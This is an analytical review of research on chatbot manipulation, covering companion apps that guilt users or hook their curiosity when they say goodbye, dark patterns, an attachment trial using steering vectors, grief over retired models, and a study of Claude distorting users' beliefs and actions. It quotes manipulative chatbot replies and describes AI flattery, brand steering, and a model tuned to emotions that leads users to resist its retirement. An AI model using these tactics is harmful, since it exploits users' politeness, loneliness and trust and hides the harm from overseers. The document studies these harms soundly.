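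Suppose instead that 10% of manipulative sessions leave the user angry at being begged to stay, and only 1% of ordinary sessions do. The likelihood ratio is now 10, so anger raises the probability that a session was manipulative from 10% to about 53%. Anger is much stronger evidence than tiredness, even though it follows fewer manipulative sessions. But an overseer who relied on anger alone would miss 90 of the 100 manipulative sessions.

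Feeling tired repeatedly isn't strong evidence either. If ten tiring sessions were independent pieces of evidence, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.2^10, or about 6. But they rarely are independent, since a heavy workload or a week of bad sleep could explain all ten. The same situation can also leave one person mildly tired and another exhausted, as *When Professional Networking Becomes Exhausting* points out.

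Fatigue is reasonable evidence that someone has too much to read, answer or supervise, and an employer who hears about it could cut the number of AI tools each person oversees. It is weaker evidence of long use, since the physicians' burnout was not correlated with how much they used AI. A manipulative system could tire people by keeping them up late, but so could harmless activities such as reading, and the company already has the length of every session in its logs. The absence of tiredness is also weak evidence against manipulation, since with the invented figures it lowers a 10% suspicion only to about 9.4%.

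## Pressure to stay when a user says goodbye

Users have an obvious reason to be angry when a companion chatbot begs them to stay, and anger is easier to trace to an AI than tiredness is. But the chatbot can also keep them talking by hinting that it has more to tell them, and few people resent that. De Freitas and colleagues looked for both kinds of message in companion apps, then tested them in three experiments.

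### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some users say goodbye before closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with each of two newer companions. The rate passed 50% among people who had sent many messages, so the most absorbed users are the most likely to say goodbye.

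The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, after which the researchers sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out." They did this 200 times with each app, in a new conversation each time, and two of them sorted the 1,200 replies by hand. They found six manipulative tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
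|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Curiosity hook | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm and adds, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
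| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as though the user had not mentioned leaving | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. De Freitas and colleagues call the curiosity hook "fear of missing out", a category that includes offers such as a selfie the user has not yet seen.

Manipulative replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It focuses on mental health, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. One app is not enough evidence that the business model makes the difference, but Flourish does show that a companion app can respond to goodbyes without manipulation.

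The published figures for the audit don't all match. The October 2025 version of the paper gives an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish, while the rate across all 1,200 goodbyes is 31%. Its closing discussion still says "nearly half", which may be left over from an earlier draft. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated" (*'I exist solely for you, remember?'*, 2025).

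The abstract also calls the 1,200 farewells "real", although no human user wrote them. The audit measures how the apps respond to new users, and regular users may see these messages more or less often. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine whether developers wrote the tactics into the apps or the tactics emerged from training.

### How long each tactic held people

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a ready-made goodbye. The control group got a friendly farewell in return, and the other groups each got one of the first five messages in the table above. Participants could then click a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time but did not tell them beforehand that they would.

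| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell (control) | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |

All five tactics reliably kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The hook had the largest effect, which De Freitas and colleagues describe as a 14-fold increase in messages. They count only the messages beyond the control group's number, so people who got the hook sent nearly 16 times as many messages as the control group. The multiple is large partly because the control group sent almost no messages. The hook added 82 seconds and a little over three messages.

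A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hook with a friendly farewell after five or fifteen minutes of chat. The hook worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to depend on an existing relationship.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the first experiment, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read the chatbot's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect on behaviour is due to a particular feeling. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words in all five manipulated groups, but not the extra time. Angry people seem to have sent a quick retort and left. Curiosity helped explain all three measures for people who got the hook. Guilt and enjoyment did not help explain any of the three.

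The second experiment gives firmer evidence about enjoyment because it directly compares randomly assigned groups. After a 15-minute chat, the hook made people more curious about what came next, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the control group did. People who got the hook rated their expected enjoyment at 57 out of 100, and the control group rated theirs at 58. The hook group scored 68 for curiosity, and the control group scored 52.

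Rated curiosity explains less of the behaviour than this suggests. In a mediation analysis, the part of the effect that runs through curiosity is

effect through curiosity = rise in curiosity × extra time per point of curiosity

After the 15-minute chats, this comes to about 6 seconds (15 points × 0.4 seconds per point). The hook added 82 seconds in the first experiment. If its total effect was similar in the second, people's curiosity ratings account for only a small part of it. The ratings may be inaccurate, since participants gave them after the extra chat and had to think back to the moment of the reply. People may also have stayed for reasons they were not asked about.

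Politeness is a likely reason people reply when a chatbot presses them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving, and 43% answered courteously. Even after the chatbot "grabbed" them by the arm, 44% were polite, and one offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Everyone who got the curiosity hook showed curiosity, often with a reply such as "Sure what is it?", but polite people usually give that answer to anyone who says "one more thing".

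Only 15% of the 250 objected. The share was 33% after coercive restraint, with objections such as "Are you threatening me?", 21% after emotional neglect and 4% after the curiosity hook. A company that searched its chat logs for protests would miss most users exposed to these tactics, including nearly all of those who got the curiosity hook.

These participants had all known Jessie for at most 15 minutes, which may be why appeals to guilt had no effect. Harvard Gazette reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. A plea like "Please don't leave, I need you" could affect those users quite differently.

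### Which tactics made people want to quit

Some participants complained without being asked. One posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where other participants called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to a former partner. De Freitas and colleagues noticed the posts and designed a third experiment to find out which tactics would damage a company. In this case, the complaints reached the people responsible for the chatbot. The complaints that De Freitas and colleagues quote are about neediness and don't mention a curiosity hook.

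In the third experiment, 1,137 participants imagined using a companion app from a fictional company and read a user's goodbye and the chatbot's reply. They then rated on 100-point scales whether they would stop using the app and whether they would criticise it to others.

| Reply to the goodbye | Intent to quit | Intent to criticise the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell (control) | 45.6 | 35.5 |
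| Curiosity hook | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| Coercive restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 |

The hook, which had kept people in the conversation longest in the first experiment, provoked no more backlash than a neutral goodbye. Participants were also no more inclined to hold the company legally liable for it or to think the company deserved to be sued. Coercive restraint, which had kept people in the conversation about two-thirds as long, raised their intent to quit by 28 points.

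The experiment is unlikely to have missed a large backlash by chance. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the hook's effect on intent to quit that runs from about 9 points below the control to 3.5 points above it. However, the control message in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", while the one in the first experiment wished people a calm and peaceful day. Some participants may have disliked the curt reply, which would make the hook look better by comparison.

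When the researchers asked directly, participants also rated every tactic, including the hook, as more manipulative than the control. De Freitas's claim to Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation goes further than this result supports. The experiment suggests that people can detect it when somebody shows them the message and asks, but that they don't mind it enough to leave. Because participants were prompted, their ratings don't show how many of the people who asked Jessie "what is it?" were suspicious at the time.

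Reading an exchange also differs from being in one, because a reader sees the promise of one more thing but never learns whether it was worth staying for. Someone who stays every night for a disappointing secret might come to resent it or get used to it. The experiments can't show which, because none followed people beyond a single session.

Suspicion seems to help if it comes in time. In an abstract for an April 2026 talk, De Freitas and colleagues add that perceiving manipulative intent suppresses engagement driven by curiosity, and they call this "an important cognitive defense". If so, the curiosity hook works best on people who suspect nothing. They are also the least likely to complain, so a company that removed only the farewells users complained about would leave the hook in place.

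### The same tactics in general-purpose chatbots

Curiosity hooks also appear outside companion apps. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) shows ChatGPT ending an answer with a teaser such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". Dark patterns are designs that trick or pressure users into acting against their own interests. The paper, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, lists 37 that could occur in chatbots, in five groups: exploiting personal data, misleading users, prolonging use, faking social and emotional connection, and pushing people to spend money.

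They class the teaser, like endless scrolling, as a way of prolonging use, and guilt at a goodbye as false emotional connection. Another of their examples is a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests taking a break after a long session. The button to continue is large, black and labeled "keep chatting". The option to leave is small, plain text that reads "This was helpful", with no indication that it ends the chat.

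Joshi and colleagues built the list from earlier catalogues of manipulative design and illustrated it with press reports and their own test conversations. They did not study users, and some of the patterns are hypothetical, such as a chatbot company charging people to avoid losing a companion's memories. The list is therefore a guide to what an auditor might look for, but it can't show how common each pattern is or who notices it.

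They also argue that dark patterns can influence people who know they are talking to a machine. The polite farewells to Jessie are consistent with this, since the researchers had told everyone that she was an AI. According to Karpas, most US state bills on chatbot safety still focus on disclosure, such as regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. Luria, one of the three, tells her that very few users are confused about that. Such a reminder would give a user no reason to suspect "one more thing".

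### What users recognise when asked, and when not

Some tactics are easier to recognise than others, even under ideal conditions. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 people, mostly students and graduates in their twenties, about 11 chatbot conversations. For each, the interviewer showed them a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same message, and asked whether the chatbot was being manipulative or deceptive. Participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics on average.

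| Tactic | Recognised by (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Simulated emotional and sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Favouring a brand | 31 |
| Posing as an authority | 29 |
| Padding out the conversation | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Hiding where information came from | 15 |

These counts depend on how blatant each example was. In the intimacy scenario, a chatbot playing a Disney princess turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and in the brand scenario, a chatbot put Amazon products into advice about sleep. A tender message from a companion, or a recommendation without a link, might have gone unnoticed by many more people. The 31 people who noticed the problem in the princess scenario had seen an obvious breach of a social rule, as had the people Jessie "grabbed".

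Participants missed the milder tactics mainly because they took them for normal chatbot behaviour. They read long answers as thorough and compliments as good manners. Others focused on whether the answer solved their problem, or assumed that the AI knew better than they did. One person who had overlooked the flattery said afterwards, "I would have been subtly influenced". Some objected to a tactic without calling it manipulation. One said that a chatbot's personal question had "crossed a line" and made them uncomfortable. The participant could feel that discomfort, but an overseer would have seen it only as a complaint about tone, if at all.

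In 57 of the 310 cases where participants recognised a tactic (18%), they still preferred the manipulative reply. Among those who recognised the tactic, only 1 of 31 preferred the reply that pushed products, but 8 of 25 preferred the flattering one. Participants also disagreed about whom to blame, naming the company, the model and sometimes the user.

People notice far less in their own conversations, where they have no neutral reply for comparison. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. At set points, the chatbot used tactics such as flattery, favouring a brand or implying that it had human feelings. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. They flagged claims to human feelings or experience most often, 14% of the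 time, and flattery only 4% of the time.

Some of this gap between the two studies comes from the materials. The chatbot wrote its messages live, and people who checked the transcripts found that it had not always used the intended tactic. Participants may also have noticed things without flagging them, as many people did with the swapped photographs. But even with a flagging tool, which most chatbot users don't have, they flagged almost nothing.

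The study also tested a browser tool that monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected manipulation. People with no tool followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations. Those who got only a warning followed 53.7%, but they did not flag significantly more messages or report more awareness afterwards. When the tool also made people write a response, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from the rate with no tool. Explaining the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance either.

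Noticing manipulation and resisting it were largely separate in this experiment. People who were harder to fool with misinformation flagged more messages but followed the recommendations about as often as everyone else. This seems to conflict with the finding that suspicion weakens the curiosity hook, but the difference may be due to what people wanted. Someone who has said goodbye already means to leave, so suspicion only has to remove the reason for staying, while someone planning a trip still needs a hotel and may book the one the chatbot is promoting even after noticing the manipulation.

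## Attachment that grows while enjoyment fades

A user can read and resent a single message that pleads with them to stay. Someone who talks to a warm, attentive chatbot every day for a month may never get such a message, but may miss the chatbot at weekends. They could easily take this as proof that the conversations were good for them. Research on addiction gives a reason to doubt that conclusion, and a large British trial has tested how far the doubt applies to AI.

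### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in severe drug or gambling addiction, people pursue something they enjoy less and less, even as it damages their health or livelihood. In milder cases, a habit that gives little pleasure takes time away from sleep, exercise or friends.

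Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendly AI could make users' liking and wanting diverge. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers they could add to a model's internal activity, for Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings are open to researchers. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions, describe invented life experiences and show personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. Humour and warmth aren't necessarily manipulative, but invented experiences give users false reasons for affection.

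Kirk and colleagues set the vector at five strengths, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of them. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers separately randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey a month later. People were not randomly assigned between the four-week and single-session studies, so comparisons between the two are less reliable than comparisons within each.

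The table compares the warm settings with the cold ones in the four-week study. Ratings are on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was | No reliable difference |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6 points |
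| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No reliable difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No reliable difference |

Sadness at the end of each week, which the researchers call separation distress, grew over the month in every group, and grew faster with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues point out that this need not be a bad sign, since excitement also fades in a good marriage while attachment deepens. They are worried because people felt less understood over the weeks, with a faster decline for warmer models, and because people's health did not improve.

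The 95% confidence interval for the warm models' effect on emotional health runs from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so they can't have done much good or harm on average. They lifted people's mood slightly right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points more than the cold models, but this benefit shrank with repetition. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal-matters group missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, because it did about as well as people who had only one session.

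### How far wanting and liking came apart

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by sadness that the conversations were over, but people can be sad about an ending without craving more. The trial also fixed how often people talked to the model, so it could not test whether they would seek out a warm one more often. In the trial's one test of behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave at once or say goodbye to the AI, which took time and earned them nothing. Forty-four percent said goodbye, but people with warm models were not reliably more likely to do so than people with cold ones. The stronger intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence of wanting, though it did not appear a month after a single session.

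The researchers also sorted participants by how their own answers had changed. For 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell. This figure includes people who used the cold models and counts any rise or fall, however slight, so it is not the share of people whom a warm AI made dependent. The published figures imply a rate of about 25% with warm models and 21% with cold ones, or one extra person for every 23 who used a warm model. The effect was larger for people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, which is closer to how people use companion chatbots. There was one extra case for every 11 of them, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold model.

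### What one participant could notice

A participant with a warm model could have noticed that the conversations had become slightly less fun and that they were sad to stop, but even these signals were faint. The average engagement rating for warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points out of 100 over the month. The sadness increased mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers also prompted participants to report it by asking every Friday how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which includes both the feeling and its cause.

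Participants could not have discovered the rest without a comparison group. Ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points a session, so over the 19 sessions after the first, the gap in engagement narrowed to

11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points

More than half of this narrowing came from people coming to like the cold models more. People with a warm model couldn't have known this, or that a colder model would have left them just as well off and less sad to stop. Some people may have been sad to lose the daily routine or the pay of £12 an hour, but people with cold models lost these too, so they can't explain the 6-point difference.

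Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button, but participants pressed it only for technical problems. At the end, 93% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. Average health did not suffer, so there may have been little harm to report, but the researchers also could not have detected the growing attachment from these reports. Counting unhappy goodbyes would have misled them, because saying goodbye left 15.8% of people with the coldest model feeling more negative towards it, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

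Engagement and attachment both peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of about +0.5 and were lower for the warmest model, which people found excessive. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 for how far they sought a relationship. The typical 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28, which is closer to the setting that created the strongest attachment than to the warmest one.

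### Well-being among other chatbot users

Chatbot design mattered even less in the other large trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly varied how people talked to it and what about, and found no significant effects of either. People who used it more did fare worse, but because they chose how much to use it, heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to use it more.

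Surveys of companion users have the same problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or confided in them a lot. Overall, though, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to want companionship, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether the chatbots then helped or hurt them.

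The survey's wording also affected how many users reported companionship. Only 11.8% chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% called their chatbot something like a friend, companion or partner when they described the relationship in their own words. A company that asked users whether they came for companionship would miss many who describe their chatbot this way.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), by many of the same researchers, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users at the start tended to still be heavy users a year later, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being. Through this indirect link, a user one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being a year later, far too little to notice. Earlier use had no significant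 direct link with later well-being.

The researchers think chatbots displace human company, since heavier users spent less time with other people in person. But they measured time with people, chatbot use and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness could equally have led people to withdraw from their friends and talk to a chatbot instead. Most of the original participants also did not return for the follow-up.

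*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that loneliness led people to turn to chatbots for company, and that this may have made them lonelier. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that researchers led by Aalto University in Finland examined a two-year period and found a similar mix of short-term comfort and possible longer-term harm.

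The observational studies thus give more cause for concern than the two trials. One explanation is that people who were already struggling are drawn to companions. Another is that harm takes longer than four weeks to appear, or falls mainly on people who seek companions out, so a trial of the general population would underestimate it. A lonely user who is still lonely after a year with a companion can't tell which explanation is right, because they can't know how the year would have gone without it.

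### When a companion changes or disappears

People notice immediately when they lose an AI companion, and they usually know why. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning, and companions that had responded in kind to users' advances began replying "let's change the subject".

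In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. After the update, posts rose from 93 a day to 374. The share that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, and posts containing the word "refund" went from 3 to 321. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad. In 60 of them, the writer blamed changes to their Replika, and in 40 the writer felt they had lost it altogether.

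The reporting chain worked here, and seven weeks later the company restored the old version for existing users. But users were complaining about the update, not about whatever had made them so attached before it.

Users object to more than losing a feature. In an experiment with 320 users of companion apps, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked some to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and distant. Those users rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for users who imagined an update that changed nothing. An option to go back to the old version reduced the rating to 39. In another experiment, the update let the companion talk to thousands more people and fall in love with hundreds of them. Users agreed that this companion was technically more capable but still mourned the old one.

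General-purpose assistants can provoke the same reaction. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model many people used in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts how users posting under the hashtag #keep4o described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as cold. OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then stopped letting other software use it in February 2026.

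Grief was only part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found people who had built their work around the way GPT-4o behaved and lost that investment overnight. Others objected mainly to having no choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted tens of thousands of posts by theme, and the largest group, at 30%, combined people's experiences with the model and their views of how OpenAI had treated them. An overseer who took every angry post as evidence of emotional dependence would have misclassified many people who were annoyed for professional reasons.

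*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 such changes on 19 platforms, including shutdowns, new filters and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. For 19 of the changes, it compares Reddit posts from the 90 days before with those from the 14 days after, using unrelated forums to account for background trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief increased at the onset of the changes. Several of these responses, including suicidal expression and grief, were stronger when the change removed something that had sustained the relationship.

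These changes are in the language of whole forums, as classified by software, so they may reflect an upset minority posting more while contented users stayed quiet. Except where users lost access completely, Do and colleagues included a change to a companion only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction, so their results can't show how often companies alter companions without upsetting anyone.

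Half of the 30 changes were made at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. This is a problem for overseeing AI by counting complaints, because if a company removes a feature that has been building unhealthy attachments, distress will surge after months of few complaints. Some of the anger may also be about how companies handled the changes, since users had no adequate warning in 20 of the 30 cases.

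### Trying to quit

Some users decide that they are addicted while they still have full access, often after trying to stop and failing. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who deleted Character.AI and came back days or weeks later. One wrote, "I always end up reinstalling it whenever I'm feeling low." In about one in eight cases the teenagers recognised that their use had become unhealthy, and in 11% they asked others how to quit.

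These teenagers could observe their own wanting quite well, but its cause is harder to observe. One who kept reinstalling the app explained, "I struggle with self-control", much as adults explain their phone use. That may be true, but it omits the app's design. An attempt to quit can't show how much of the wanting comes from the design and how much from a low mood that the app relieves.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) divides self-described addiction into escapist roleplay, artificial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people compulsively pursue information. Among Reddit entries that rated ways of recovering, the most common method was to break the habit, often by deleting the app or account. It helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. People who post about addiction have already noticed a problem and blamed the chatbot for it, so we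 can't tell from their posts how many others have the same habit without noticing a problem.

### Dependence or a valued bond

We would expect distress at losing a companion both from someone who had become dependent on it and from someone who had lost a good friend. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* includes both interpretations of the #keep4o protest. It treats the protest as grief over a broken attachment, but also cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

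There is a strong case that some users' attachment is a bond they value. Replika users who answered a survey on Reddit felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. Others rated how much they would mourn their Replika at 64 out of 100, higher than for a favourite app, brand or car but lower than for a pet, at 75. Few people would call grief for a dog a symptom of dependence. These enthusiasts were recruited from fan communities and may not be typical of users, but they also have the most to lose.

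There is evidence that the comfort is real, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard produced the relief. In another study, daily texting with a companion relieved loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned fellow participant, but an isolated person may not have anyone to text. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* notes that De Freitas does not consider attachment to an AI inherently harmful. He distinguishes secure attachment from dysfunctional attachment, which can develop when a companion becomes unreliable, for instance after an abrupt update. On that view, a company can cause some of the anxiety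 that an observer would later mistake for dependence.

The Kirk trial does not refute any of this. It found no average benefit in a sample of ordinary adults, but some of them could have gained while others lost. Users' grief also doesn't prove that they benefited. Under Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between feelings and their causes, "I miss it" is more credible than "it was good for me", because the first reports a feeling and the second makes a claim about cause.

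The strength of the distress can't show which kind of attachment a person had, because both can hurt badly when they end. It would be more useful to know whether the person slept, worked and saw friends while they had the companion, and how they got on later without it. Do and colleagues could detect grief in forum posts from the 14 days after each change, but that period is too short to show whether people who lost a companion were worse off or relieved three months later.

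## Regret after acting on AI advice

Grief over a lost AI companion can't show whether the companion was good for its user. Someone who sends a difficult text message written by a chatbot usually gets better evidence, and sooner, because the recipient replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the aftereffects of such messages and other advice in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some users bitterly regretted sending Claude's words. Others had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, sometimes with serious consequences, and thanked it.

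### Distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions

The researchers define an AI as disempowering when it makes people's beliefs about a situation less accurate, moves their value judgments away from values they actually hold, or leads them to act against those values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If a chatbot convinces her that the land is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there, it has distorted her beliefs. If she knows what the forest contains but the chatbot leads her, without her noticing, to accept that economic needs should come first, it has distorted her value judgment. She might also know the facts and still want to protect the forest, but ask the chatbot to write her public comment because she is short of time. If the comment doesn't express her position, the chatbot has distorted her action.

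These categories are wider than manipulation, since a chatbot can misstate someone's position through simple error, without exploiting anything. In its own account of the research, Anthropic also stresses that users ask for what they get, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", usually accept the answer with little resistance, and give up their judgment voluntarily. But a request doesn't rule out manipulation. A chatbot that tells a jealous husband it is "100% certain" about his wife's motives exploits his wish for confirmation, even though he asked. The research therefore counts some manipulation together with much advice that was merely wrong or unsuitable, and offers no way to separate them.

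Sharma and colleagues could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, and who could misuse that control but need not. Similarly, a user who asks Claude what to text a love interest before nearly every message, and sends each answer unchanged, may or may not end up misrepresenting himself. The researchers counted a distortion as realised only if the conversation contained some sign that it had happened.

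### How often the researchers found each kind

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion from none to severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had occurred.

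| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgments | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

The percentages come to roughly 720 conversations with a realised false belief and 270 with a realised distortion of action. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 48,000 cases of the first kind and 18,000 of the second. They would cluster in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

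Claude most often risked distorting users' actions by writing the whole script for them. In some conversations about dating, it supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Users replied "perfect" or "I'll send this" and came back for the next message.

### Regretted messages and lasting beliefs

One summary of realised distortions of action covers about 50 cases in which people sent love interests, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many senders regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "I regretted it instantly", "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". Some recipients blocked or rejected them, and some quarrels got worse. A language model wrote the summary and chose the quoted phrases as illustrations, so they may not be anyone's exact words.

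These users felt the harm, blamed the AI and complained, but they complained to the chatbot, and Anthropic's staff don't necessarily read such remarks. The researchers found these complaints by running an automated search over a sample of the company's traffic.

A second summary covers about 50 people who had come to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a love interest had hidden feelings for them. They told Claude "you've opened my eyes" and "the puzzle pieces are fitting together". They acted on these beliefs by sending confrontational messages, ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Some lost money or friends, damaged their health or got into legal trouble. Most still held their beliefs and expressed no regret.

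Both groups had acted and suffered for it, so painful consequences alone can't explain why only one group regretted what it did.

### How users rated these conversations

The researchers also ran the same analysis on 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received positive ratings more often than average, as did those in which users actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations that actually distorted users' actions or value judgments received positive ratings substantially less often than average.

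People probably rate conversations they found unusually good or bad, so the sample does not represent ordinary use. Timing may also have inflated the good ratings. The share of positive ratings rose from about 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and conversations with potential distortion became more common over the same period. The researchers found the same pattern across topics, but they compared these conversations with a single average for the whole period. Later conversations would score up to four points above that average even if users were indifferent to the distortion. The ratings also don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

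The low ratings for distorted value judgments deserve the least weight, because the cases the classifier flagged in the rated set are unconfirmed. The researchers found no realised case among the 1.5 million conversations and no genuine example on which to test the classifier.

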